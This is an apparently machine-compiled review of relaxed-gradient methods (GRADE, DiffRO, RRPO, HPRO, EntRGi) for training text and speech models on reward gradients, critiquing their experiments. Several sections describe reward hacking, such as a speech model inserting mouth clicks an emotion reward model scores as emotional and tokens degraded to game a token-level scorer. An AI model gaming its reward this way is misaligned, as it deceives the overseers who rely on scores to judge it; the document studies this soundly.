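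The straight-through gradient can remain biased as τ approaches zero, whereas the bias of a fully soft Gumbel-softmax gradient disappears. For example, if the reward for a mixture of tokens A and B is e³, where e is B's weight, then A scores 0 and B scores 1. The true gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is B's probability. In the limit, the average straight-through gradient is p(1 − p) times the mean of the reward's slopes at the two tokens. These slopes are 0 and 3, so the gradient is 50 percent too large at any probability. For the earlier arch-shaped reward, the slopes of +4 and −4 cancel, which correctly gives zero. But if the slopes at both tokens are negative, the straight-through gradient favors A even when B scores higher.

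Plain mixtures also compare less favorably with the straight-through estimator than Zhu and colleagues suggest, because the limit they give for mixtures concerns the reward, while the one for straight-through concerns the gradient. In the e³ example with p = 0.99, the mixture's score of 0.97 is close to the hard-token average of 0.99, but its gradient is 2.9 times the true one, a larger relative error than the straight-through estimator's.

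In Zhu and colleagues' image experiments, plain mixtures trained more steadily than the straight-through version. The generator put nearly all the probability on one token at each position, so images decoded from mixtures and from sampled tokens looked almost identical. Raising the softmax temperature blurred the mixtures and worsened both quality and stability. Zhu and colleagues caution that text is more sensitive to small changes than images are, since changing a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical.

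In Gerlach's networks, the gradient predicted the effect of a hard choice well when a node was set to its top gate. The predicted and actual changes in loss had average correlation coefficients between 0.58 and 0.99, depending on the layer and architecture. But when Gerlach instead chose the gate with the greatest predicted improvement, the coefficients ranged from −0.63 to 0.45, and the loss often rose. The top gate usually changes a node's output very little, while the gates chosen by gradient changed it too much for the prediction to be reliable.

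Newer estimators try to improve on this. ReinMax estimates the difference in reward between two tokens from the slopes at both, while the basic straight-through estimator uses the slope at only one. ReinMax's estimate is exact for a quadratic reward such as the arch, but not for e³. Wang and Bui's *Beyond ReinMax* adds techniques that reduce the noise in ReinMax's estimates. ReDGE replaces the single softmax with a diffusion process, which turns random noise into a nearly one-hot vector over several steps, and backpropagates through those steps. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) keeps the usual straight-through estimator but sets separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes. In logic gate networks, a low forward temperature kept the choice of gate nearly hard, while a high backward temperature spread the gradient over more gates.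 The trained networks used the 16 gates more evenly than networks trained with the other methods tested.

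## GRADE: a sentiment reward backpropagated through generated text

GRADE trains a pretrained language model on a reward, using the straight-through estimator and an annealing schedule. Nel, who submitted the paper on December 30, 2025, proposes the method as a replacement for policy gradients. In the experiment, a model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from a sentiment score backpropagated through each generated text. Tone is closer to alignment than the games, images and translations in the earlier experiments, but the experiment did not test honesty or refusal.

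### The training loop

The name stands for Gumbel-softmax Relaxation for Alignment via Differentiable Estimation. For each prompt, the training program takes these steps:

1. Compute the logits for the next token and keep the 256 largest.
2. Turn them into a soft token with Gumbel-softmax.
3. Append the token's embedding to the context, then return to step 1 until the continuation is finished.
4. Pass all the token weights to the reward model, which has the same vocabulary and uses them to mix its own embeddings, and compute the reward.
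5. Measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model.
6. Backpropagate through all of these steps and update the model.

The method has two versions. The soft version passes mixtures to both the next step and the reward model. GRADE-STE uses the straight-through estimator and passes on hard tokens instead. Both minimize

loss = −reward + β × KL(model ‖ original model)

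with β set to 0.1. The KL term makes it costly to drift away from the original model, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such penalties as a guard against reward hacking.

GRADE-STE generates ordinary text that any program could score, but its update also needs the derivative of the score, so it cannot use human ratings or rule-based checks.

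### The experiment

Nel trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, using LoRA. Each prompt was the first one or two sentences of an IMDB film review, and the model wrote up to 64 more tokens. The reward model was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top. After training on 5,000 reviews, the classifier identified the sentiment of new ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. The reward appears to be the probability that the classifier gives to a positive label.

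The comparison included two policy gradient methods, REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization). REINFORCE, the basic method, here subtracted a running average of the reward to reduce noise. PPO, the most common choice for this kind of training, also limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Every method had 250 updates of 16 texts each, and the training, validation and test prompts came from different reviews.

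| Method | Training reward, late in the run | Best validation reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | about 0.75 | 0.686 | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE | about 0.55 | 0.654 | 0.617 |
| GRADE, soft version | about 0.35 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| PPO | about 0.50 | 0.573 | 0.510 |

GRADE-STE scored 50 percent higher than PPO on the test prompts, but Nel does not report repeating the runs with different random seeds. The standard deviations of the test rewards (between 0.31 and 0.38 for the three methods other than the soft version) presumably describe differences between texts rather than between runs. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of each training run, so they can't show whether a second run would give the same result.

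The policy gradient methods may also have had too little training. All four methods used the same learning rate, although their gradients differed greatly in size. REINFORCE took about one hour and GRADE-STE about two, so REINFORCE could have had about twice as many updates in the same time.

### Almost no annealing

The schedule was set to lower the relaxation temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature had only reached about 1.8.

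Nel's plot of reward against temperature shows generally higher rewards at lower temperatures. But the temperature fell at every step, so longer training could also explain the higher rewards. Nel concludes that the course of training matters more than the exact temperature, though no run used a different temperature schedule. Researchers working on logic gate networks and program synthesis did vary the temperature or the speed of cooling, and found that both had large effects.

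A temperature of 1.8 is high compared with other work. Most of the Gumbel-softmax studies that Huijben and colleagues reviewed ended training at 1.0 or below. Training in *SofT-GRPO*, which applies a policy gradient to soft reasoning tokens, collapsed when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.25.

Suppose the model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other 255. Before the noise, the preferred token's weight in the mixture is only 0.22 at a temperature of 1.8 but more than 0.999 at 0.5. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, but the soft version probably never trained on anything close to hard text.

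### Why the soft version scored higher on hard text

The soft version's reward was about 0.35 in training and 0.590 on the test prompts. This looks like the reverse of the usual discretization gap, since the model performed better once its choices became discrete. Nel interprets the gap between training and validation rewards as a sign of good generalization and suggests that soft tokens act as regularization.

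But the two scores may not measure the same thing. In training, the classifier scored mixtures of tokens, each of which depended on earlier mixtures. In the test, it scored sampled hard tokens, like the reviews it had been trained on. The rise from 0.35 to 0.590 could therefore come entirely from giving the classifier readable text, even if the model had learned nothing. Separating the effect of training from the effect of the input format would require scoring the same trained model on the same prompts, using both mixtures and sampled tokens.

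GRADE-STE doesn't have this problem because it passes hard tokens to the reward model in training as well. Its training and test rewards were almost the same. Its test reward was 0.077 higher than its best validation reward, which Nel also attributes to good generalization. But neither set of prompts was used in training, so the test prompts could just have been easier. Validation also ran only every 100 steps, so the model could have improved further before the final test.

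Nel acknowledges the train-test mismatch and writes that GRADE-STE's strong test performance "suggests this mismatch is manageable", but that "it remains a theoretical concern". The mismatch describes the soft version better than GRADE-STE, whose forward computation already uses hard tokens. GRADE-STE's test score therefore shows that a relaxed gradient can raise the reward of hard text, but not that behavior learned on soft tokens carries over.

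### Unstable and misleadingly stable gradients

Nel reports a gradient spread of 0.003 for GRADE-STE, 0.050 for REINFORCE and 68.44 for the soft version of GRADE, whose gradient norms sometimes exceeded 200. Nel labels these figures as variances in the results table but calls them standard deviations in the text. If they are standard deviations, the variance of GRADE-STE's gradient was about 200 times lower than REINFORCE's, not 14 times lower as Nel states in the abstract.

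Nel attributes the soft version's instability to a mismatch between soft and hard tokens during training. But this version used no hard continuation tokens in training, so the mismatch must be between the soft mixtures and the text both networks had trained on. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that reward models need realistic hard tokens to give reliable gradients.

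The length of the text may add to the problem. Every soft token affects the later ones, so backpropagation multiplies derivatives across as many as 64 steps. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in simulated robots, where gradient variance can explode as the simulation gets longer. GRADE-STE multiplies as many derivatives but computes them at hard tokens, which may keep them smaller. The training program scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1, which limits the size of an update, but the update can still point in the wrong direction.

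Nel also offers a proof sketch that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the plain policy gradient, under mild conditions on the reward. The soft version's own figure, more than 1,000 times that of REINFORCE, is hard to reconcile with this claim. The earlier example of two tokens with equal logits and a reward equal to B's weight is a counterexample. The true gradient there is 0.25, and the estimates compare as follows:

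| Gradient estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | 0.25 | 0 |
| Relaxed, τ = 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Relaxed, τ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

At τ = 0.1, the relaxed gradient is noisier than the plain policy gradient, even though the reward is linear. At GRADE's temperature of 1.8, the relaxed gradient is much less noisy, but it is less than half the correct size. The straight-through gradient is identical to the relaxed gradient here because the reward has the same slope everywhere. Subtracting the average reward happens to remove all the noise from the policy gradient because the two tokens are equally likely.

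*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, finds no universal ranking of gradient estimators by variance. In its comparisons on simple functions of a normally distributed variable, the estimator that backpropagates through the sample has higher variance when the function is more sharply peaked, and can go from least noisy to noisiest. A reward model that reacts strongly to small changes in its input could also raise this estimator's variance.

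Low measured variance also doesn't mean a gradient is accurate. Onoda and colleagues describe rewards that change almost abruptly, so that the gradient is near zero for most samples and enormous for a few. A small batch can miss those few samples and make a badly wrong estimate look precise. The straight-through estimator is also biased, and more samples don't remove the bias. Multiplying the reward by 0.1 would cut the variance by a factor of 100 without making the gradient more informative, so the spread is meaningful only relative to the average gradient.

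The variance of GRADE-STE's rewards within windows of 50 steps was 0.055, the highest of the four methods and about twice that of REINFORCE. Nel attributes this to continued improvement, but most of the variation must have another cause, since even a steady rise from 0 to 0.75 within a single window would produce a variance of only 0.047.

### What the higher reward could mean

Nel does not report a score for the untrained model, so it is hard to tell how much any method improved it. REINFORCE's KL divergence from the original model stayed near zero, which suggests that it barely changed the model. If so, the untrained model would also score roughly 0.6 on the test prompts, which would mean that the soft version learned nothing useful, PPO made the model worse, and GRADE-STE gained about 0.15.

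This is only a rough estimate. For a reward between 0 and 1, the KL divergence limits the change in average reward to √(KL/2). A KL of 0.1 would look close to zero on a plot that extends to 12, but it allows a change of up to 0.22.

GRADE-STE's KL reached about 10 to 12. The objective penalizes KL, and with β at 0.1 the penalty would be 1.0 to 1.2, more than the highest possible reward. By this measure, the original model was better than the trained one. Nel instead presents the high KL as a benefit of stable gradients, which allow larger changes to the model. Nel also reports that GRADE-STE's loss fell throughout training, which does not fit these numbers, so the plotted KL may be on a different scale from the penalty.

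If the KL figures are correct, the model changed far more than a positive tone required. For example, if the original model continued every prompt positively 60 percent of the time, discarding its negative texts would give a model that is always positive, with a KL of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. GRADE-STE's KL was about 20 times as large, and it still didn't reach a reward of 0.8. The extra change could be harmless variation in style, a loss of fluency, or a tendency to use phrases that the classifier overrates.

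The test reward comes from the same reward model as in training, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The test prompts were new, so the score shows that the model didn't just learn to continue particular training prompts. But if it learned phrases that the classifier scores too highly, they would work just as well on new prompts. The classifier's accuracy of more than 90 percent applies to reviews written by people, not to text optimized to raise its score.

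Reward gradients are well suited to finding such weaknesses. Renard, Gabriel and colleagues point out in *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) that the jailbreaking technique Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the same kind of signal to find effective token strings. Policy gradients can also lead to reward hacking, but only by reinforcing texts that the model samples.

### A more decisive test

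A stronger experiment would first score the untrained model, then run each trained model on the same prompts with soft tokens, greedy decoding and sampling to measure the discretization gap directly. Each method would need several seeds and its own learning rate.

Researchers could check for reward hacking by having people or an independent classifier judge sentiment and fluency. They could also plot reward against KL for each method, since a higher reward is more convincing if the model has moved no further from the original. Runs that complete the annealing schedule and runs at fixed temperatures would show whether the soft version failed because its mixtures were too blurred.

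### Reward gradients as a supplement

The two closest later methods keep policy gradients and use the relaxed gradient only to improve them. Both build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards, and every token in the answer receives the same advantage.

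Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use a straight-through gradient to divide an answer's advantage among its tokens. For each sampled token they compute

d = g · k

where g is the relaxed gradient of the reward with respect to the logits at that position, and k is the change in logits that makes the sampled token more likely. A positive d predicts that a higher probability for this token would raise the reward. In a good answer, tokens with a high d are reinforced more strongly, and in a bad answer, those with a low d are suppressed more strongly. The weights range from 0.25 to 4 and average 1 over the answer.

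The reward of the hard text still determines whether the answer's tokens become more or less likely, so a biased gradient can give a token too much or too little weight but can't reverse the token's update. Hu and colleagues also hold the sampled text fixed when they compute the gradient, so they don't backpropagate through a chain of generated tokens.

They trained models on general instructions and report their method's results over three seeds. They evaluated the models with both the training reward and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers are preferred to reference answers.

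| Starting model | Reward model score, GRPO | Reward model score, weighted tokens | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 10.87 | 13.35 | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 13.75 | 14.43 | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 4.55 | 11.80 | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19.61 | 24.73 | 21.6% | 27.1% |

The relaxed gradient helped most with the Qwen base model. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among each answer's tokens, the AlpacaEval score fell from 49.6 to 32.6 percent, below ordinary GRPO. The gain therefore depended on which tokens received the larger weights. The instruction-tuned Qwen model gained 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds of 1.6 points.

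With the Llama base model, the reward model score was more than double GRPO's, but the result on AlpacaEval, an independent judgment, was less than 3 points higher. A test like Nel's, which used only the training reward, would have made the improvement look much larger.

Renard and colleagues limit the role of the gradient even further. Their model writes eight tokens to connect the opening of a story to a later passage, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to those tokens and the passage. For each sampled answer, the reward gradient estimates the effect of every possible one-token replacement:

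estimated reward = R(y) + (e_new − e_old) · ∇R

Here e_old and e_new are the one-hot vectors of the old and new tokens. The training program discards replacements to which the model assigns very low probability, computes the actual reward of the most promising ones, and keeps a replacement only if its reward is higher than the original answer's. It checks the actual reward because the estimate can be unreliable for large changes, as Gerlach found when choosing logic gates by their predicted improvement.

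Renard and colleagues compared this method with GRPO over five seeds, giving both the same number of reward evaluations. The average reward was similar, with GRPO slightly ahead in some cases. But with the gradient-guided replacements, the best of eight sampled answers scored higher throughout training, and the answers remained more varied.

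## DiffRO: a reward backpropagated through speech tokens

Researchers at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab added reward gradients to CosyVoice, a published speech system. Their method, DiffRO (Differentiable Reward Optimization), resembles GRADE, but the model produces speech, and the main reward measures whether another network can recover the words. The experiments tested pronunciation, similarity to a speaker's voice and emotional expression, but not honesty or refusal. Unlike Nel's experiment, some used human listeners.

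### Scoring speech before it becomes sound

CosyVoice generates speech in three stages. A language model converts text into speech tokens. In CosyVoice 3, each second of speech takes 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 6,561. A flow-matching model then turns the tokens into a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio.

DiffRO trains only the language model. As Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) describe it in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, the training program takes these steps:

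1. Compute the language model's probabilities for each speech token.
2. Draw a sample from them with Gumbel-softmax.
3. Pass the samples to a recognizer, a network that turns speech tokens back into text, and compute the probability that it gives to the original text.
4. Backpropagate from the logarithm of this probability to the language model.

As in GRADE, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the model close to the original. Gao, Du and Zhang score tokens instead of audio because the two later stages take a lot of compute to run. Different samples of the same sentence also tend to sound so alike that they are hard to sort into the good and bad examples other methods require.

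Neither this paper nor *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same method, specifies whether the recognizer receives mixtures or hard tokens. A later paper with two of the original authors, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), writes the sampling step as Gumbel-softmax with the subscript "hard". In common machine learning software, that setting selects the straight-through estimator. So DiffRO probably gives the recognizer hard tokens and relaxes only the gradient, though the first experiments may have differed.

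The formula in *CosyVoice 3* also conditions each sampled token on the correct earlier tokens, not on earlier samples. If the program follows the formula, mixtures never become the model's next input, and gradients don't pass through a long chain of generated tokens as they do in GRADE. Results from DiffRO are therefore evidence about what a model learns from a relaxed gradient, but only weak evidence about what it learns from soft inputs. Training this way also has the drawback of exposure bias, because the deployed model has to continue from its own tokens.

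### Fewer errors in the finished speech

To measure pronunciation, the researchers transcribed the generated audio with separate speech recognizers and compared the transcripts with the intended text. This is a stronger test than Nel's because the reward was computed without using either the recognizers or the audio. The table shows results for two sizes of CosyVoice 3, before and after DiffRO. Error rates count wrong characters in Chinese and wrong words in English. Speaker similarity compares the generated voice with the recording it should imitate, and 1 is a perfect match.

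| Model and test set | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, Chinese | 1.16 | 0.75 | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| 0.5 billion, English | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.718 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 billion, difficult Chinese | 6.08 | 5.09 | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Chinese | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.781 | 0.775 |
| 1.5 billion, English | 2.21 | 1.45 | 0.720 | 0.695 |
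| 1.5 billion, difficult Chinese | 5.83 | 5.66 | 0.758 | 0.750 |

On a second benchmark, with noisier source recordings, the smaller model's error rate fell in all nine languages, by 26 percent (Chinese) to 69 percent (Korean). It also fell in all twelve tests in which a voice recorded in one language spoke another. When a Chinese voice spoke Korean, the rate dropped from 41.0 to 16.9 percent.

Gao, Du and Zhang report that DiffRO also lowered the older CosyVoice 2's error rate, from 1.56 to 0.78 percent in Chinese and from 2.75 to 1.89 percent in English. In a version fine-tuned on five speakers, DiffRO beat direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a reward gradient. The English error rate was 2.57 percent with DiffRO, 3.28 percent with direct preference optimization and 4.26 percent with neither. The size of CosyVoice 2's Korean gain is uncertain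 because Gao, Du and Zhang give a starting error rate of 7.43 percent, while *CosyVoice 3* gives 19.7 percent.

These gains are in discrete outputs, since the deployed model generates hard tokens. The discretization gap is unknown because the researchers didn't also score the trained models with soft tokens. How much better the speech sounds is also unclear. The recognizers now make fewer errors on the larger model's speech than on human recordings, which have error rates of 1.26 percent in Chinese and 2.14 percent in English on the same tests.

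Speaker similarity fell slightly in every row of the table. The largest drop was for CosyVoice 2 on difficult English sentences, from 66.7 to 62.4 on a scale of 100. Du and colleagues see this as a sign of "hacking", since the reward doesn't measure similarity. They suggest rewarding similarity too, but expect that this could increase pronunciation errors.

### A change that stopped at the tokens

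Gao, Du and Zhang trained a version of the recognizer that also predicts emotion, age, gender and sound quality from speech tokens, then used it as a reward model to push CosyVoice 2 toward a chosen quality score between 1 and 5. They scored the language model's tokens with the reward model, the audio with a separate network, and the tokens from re-encoding the audio with the reward model again.

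| Target quality | Generated tokens | Audio | Audio encoded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the token score fell by 1.62 points, but the audio score fell by only 0.07. The reward model's own score for the encoded audio fell by just 0.41, about a quarter of the drop for the tokens, so the use of different scorers doesn't explain the gap. Gao, Du and Zhang explain that the language model learned to produce noisy tokens, which the later stages cleaned up because they had trained on clean audio.

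If the tokens were already hard, relaxation did not cause this loss. It arises because the reward model scored the speech tokens rather than the final audio that listeners hear. The pronunciation training was less susceptible to this problem because the later stages have to preserve the words.

### Clicks that score as emotion

After training with emotion rewards, the share of CosyVoice 3's recordings that a classifier recognized as happy rose from 64 to 98 percent, even though the texts didn't sound happy. For sad speech, the share rose from 44 to 50 percent, and for angry speech from 48 to 68 percent. But the classifier came from the same family, emotion2vec, that Gao, Du and Zhang had used to label emotions for their reward model. If CosyVoice 3's reward model learned from similar labels, the classifier could misclassify the same sounds, inflating these gains.

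Results from human listeners were less favorable. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO to express five emotions. They found that the trained model inserted mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which the reward model wrongly scored as emotional. They do not report how often this happened. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances for each method on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings with 95 percent confidence intervals.

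| Training method | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, no further training | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Supervised fine-tuning here is ordinary training on recordings of emotional speech. Wang and colleagues call DiffRO's naturalness "substantially lower", but the two intervals overlap (3.48 to 3.74 for DiffRO and 3.65 to 3.79 for fine-tuning). If the ratings are treated as independent, fine-tuning's 0.11 advantage could plausibly be anything from −0.04 to 0.26. DiffRO's higher emotion rating suggests that it learned some real expression along with the clicks. The ratings are consistent with reward hacking, but the clicks are better evidence for it.

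RRPO (Robust Reward Policy Optimization) keeps DiffRO's training method and changes the reward model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 recordings that people had labeled by emotion, using three regularizers:

- Label smoothing sets the target for the correct emotion at 0.92 instead of 1 and gives each of the four others 0.02.
- Energy-adaptive mixup adds a piece of one recording to another and mixes their labels according to the length and loudness of the added piece. The aim is to make scores change gradually between emotions, so that a tiny change in sound can't earn a large reward.
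- Adversarial training shifts the reward model's internal representation in the direction that most increases its error, then trains it to give the right answer anyway.

With the new reward model, listeners rated naturalness 0.20 points higher than with DiffRO, a clearer difference than the one between DiffRO and fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the regularizers caused the improvement. The unimproved reward model in Wang and colleagues' comparison classifies one English dataset with 66.0 percent accuracy, the same figure that Gao, Du and Zhang report for the original, so it was probably not trained on the 10,000 labeled recordings. Training on these recordings alone might have made the new reward model harder to exploit. Fine-tuning a reward model on the same recordings without regularizers would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues also infer robustness from accuracy on recordings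 of people, which is weak evidence of how the reward model handles sounds that a speech model has learned to produce in order to raise its score.

The language model produced the clicks as hard tokens, the later stages turned those tokens into sound, and people heard the clicks. If they had existed only in mixtures of tokens, hard decoding would have removed them. So a behavior can transfer fully to discrete outputs and still be the wrong behavior. Measuring the discretization gap would not reveal this, because the same reward model would score the clicks highly in both relaxed and discrete form.

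### When emotion crowds out words

In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of hacking to the fact that each speech token carries both words and tone, so a change that strengthens the emotion can damage the words. Their reward model first splits the speech tokens into a content stream and a style stream, then scores how recognizable the words are in the first and the emotion in the second. Training adds rewards in three stages, progressing from short stretches of sound to words and whole sentences. It uses the straight-through estimator throughout and lowers the relaxation temperature from 2 to 1 and then to 0.8.

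The clearest result comes from removing rewards. The full method reduced the word error rate of a fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 from 5.42 to 4.02 percent and raised its emotional similarity score from 0.641 to 0.672. Training on emotion alone, without any reward for content, raised the error rate to 13.61 percent and lowered the similarity score to 0.584, so the finished speech was worse even by a measure of emotion. This could be another case of reward hacking, although garbled words may also have lowered the emotion score.

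Nie and colleagues could not run DiffRO because its code isn't public. They simulated it by removing their method's rewards for short stretches of sound and for the emotion of individual words. This gave a word error rate of 4.35 percent, close to the full method's 4.02 percent, and they do not report repeated runs. The rewards changed whenever the temperature did, so the experiment also can't show whether annealing helped.

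### Do reward gradients make hacking worse?

Wang and colleagues argue that DiffRO amplifies any flaw in the reward model because its gradient gives a precise direction and size for every update, whereas policy gradients only estimate the direction. However, DiffRO's gradient is still biased for discrete tokens.

A policy gradient would also reinforce clicks, but only after the model had produced one, and the reward would then apply to the whole recording. A reward gradient can raise the probability of the specific token responsible for the click, even before the model has ever sampled it. TheRELAXATION temperature affects how strongly this happens, because a token with almost no weight in the mixture receives almost no gradient. If a click token's logit is 10 below the leading token's, its weight before noise is about 0.00005 at a temperature of 1 but 0.007 at 2. A high temperature should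 therefore make such exploits easier to find.

Experiments with image generators give this argument some support. *ImageReFL* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which backpropagated rewards produced higher scores than policy gradients but often also led to visual artifacts and less varied images. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) trained a fast image generator to imitate a slow one, comparing a policy gradient with backpropagation under the same reward and training budget. The distance between generated and real images (lower is better) was 18.84 with the policy gradient and 21.72 with backpropagation for one reward, and 18.60 and 19.76 for another. However, they had to cut the backward pass short to save memory, and they removed the random noise from generation in the backpropagation runs, so the gradient may not be the cause of the difference. With longer training, their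 policy gradient method also produced artifacts while its reward kept rising.

In speech, policy gradients have led to reward hacking at least as obvious as DiffRO's. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) used GRPO, a policy gradient method, to reduce transcription errors. The resulting model had the lowest error rate of the systems tested, but its voice became monotonous and listeners liked it less than the error rate would suggest. Adding a reward for speaker similarity raised similarity but produced recordings that often failed to end. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned to speak slowly and pause too often. The reward model scored this speech at about 3.5 to 3.7 and real speech at 2.7, but older listeners gave the GRPO model's speech some of the lowest ratings in the study.

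None of these speech experiments compares the two kinds of gradient on the same reward, and the RRPO listening test did not include a policy gradient method. Gao, Li and colleagues made that comparison with CosyVoice 2 and a reward for correct pronunciation. Similarity is on a scale of 100.

| Training method | Chinese error (%) | Chinese similarity | English error (%) | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
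| None | 4.28 | 77.64 | 6.07 | 70.87 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 77.00 | 5.69 | 70.01 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 77.26 | 5.97 | 70.26 |
| Both, unfiltered | 3.78 | 77.04 | 6.24 | 70.13 |
| Both, filtered | 3.38 | 76.73 | 5.40 | 69.97 |
| Both, filtered, with a duration reward | 3.33 | 77.37 | 5.28 | 70.41 |

DiffRO reduced errors more than GRPO but also lost more speaker similarity. In Chinese, it lost 0.74 points of similarity for each point of error it removed, slightly more than GRPO's 0.67. In English, the ratios were 2.2 for DiffRO and 6.1 for GRPO, but GRPO reduced errors so little that its ratio is unreliable. GRPO also deteriorated quickly after about 1,500 training steps, while DiffRO remained stable. This comparison gives little sign that reward gradients are riskier, but it tested pronunciation, which is easier to check than emotion, and no listeners rated the two methods for clicks or other artifacts.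 A decisive test would train both methods on the same emotion reward model and have people compare recordings with equal rewards.

The last three rows show that the methods can work together. Some of GRPO's sampled recordings repeat tokens or never stop, and applying DiffRO to these made results worse. The filter therefore applies DiffRO only to recordings with above-average rewards. Reward-trained models also tend to speak more slowly, which makes their words easier to recognize, and the duration reward counters this tendency.

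Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a similar combination in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, a production system that also rewards variety and natural pauses. They found that lowering the error rate consistently made speech less natural and expressive, so they did not minimize it. The system's error rate on the standard Chinese test is 0.84 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for the larger CosyVoice 3 model after DiffRO.

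## Reward gradients in diffusion language models

The models in GRADE and DiffRO generate tokens from left to right. A diffusion language model instead revises the whole text over many steps, so a reward model can score a complete but provisional draft at each step. Most experiments with this approach measured reward scores, general answer quality, or predicted properties of DNA and proteins. One small test covered toxic language, but no experiment tested honesty or refusal.

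### How a masked diffusion model writes

A masked diffusion model has an extra token in its vocabulary, a blank called a mask. It starts with a mask at every position and repeats these steps until none are left:

1. Compute the probabilities for all masked positions at once, from the prompt and the tokens chosen so far.
2. Select one or more positions to fill. Dream-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, selects those where it is most certain.
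3. Sample a hard token for each selected position and leave the others masked.

The entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how uncertain the token distribution is. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

A token stays fixed once the model has chosen it. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025) contrast this with uniform-state diffusion models, which can change tokens in later steps and so correct earlier mistakes.

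*EntRGi* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to guide a diffusion language model's output without changing either model's parameters. Before filling each position, the method gives the reward model the tokens chosen so far, along with embeddings that represent the undecided positions. It then backpropagates from the score to the logits at those positions and adjusts the logits to raise the score. By default it does this three times, then samples the next discrete token from the adjusted probabilities.

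The diffusion model takes only hard tokens and masks as input, so mixing errors can't build up in its context. A relaxation mismatch can enter only through the reward model's input and the gradient.

### Two kinds of error

An undecided position can be represented by a soft embedding or a hard one:

soft: ē = Σᵢ qᵢEᵢ

hard: ẽ = Eₓ, with token x sampled from q

Here q is the probability distribution over tokens at a position, and E is the reward model's embeddings. A soft-only method gives the reward model the mixture ē, but the reward model was trained on real tokens, so its response to a mixture may be unreliable. The straight-through estimator instead gives it ẽ, the embedding of a real token, which it can score properly. The estimator then uses the reward's gradient at ẽ to update q, even though the gradient at ē may be different.

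Tejaswi and colleagues express both problems as distances from ê, the embedding that the reward model actually receives:

alignment error = distance from ê to the nearest real token

approximation error = distance from ê to the soft embedding ē

The soft-only method has no approximation error, but its alignment error is the distance from the soft embedding to the nearest real token. The straight-through estimator removes this alignment error but introduces an approximation error equal to the distance between the hard and soft embeddings.

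A simplified case shows how these distances grow with entropy. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If the model splits its probability evenly between n tokens, the soft embedding is √(1 − 1/n) away from each of them. The distance is 0 for one token, 0.71 for two, 0.95 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. Both errors therefore rise steeply when the probability is spread over just a few tokens, then level off.

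But a small approximation error doesn't guarantee a good update, because a mixture can score well even when its hard tokens don't, as in the earlier two-token example.

### Weighting by entropy

EntRGi (Entropy-aware Reward Guidance) divides the error between the two kinds. It gives the reward model

ê = ē + sg(w(ẽ − ē)), with w = H(q) / ln K

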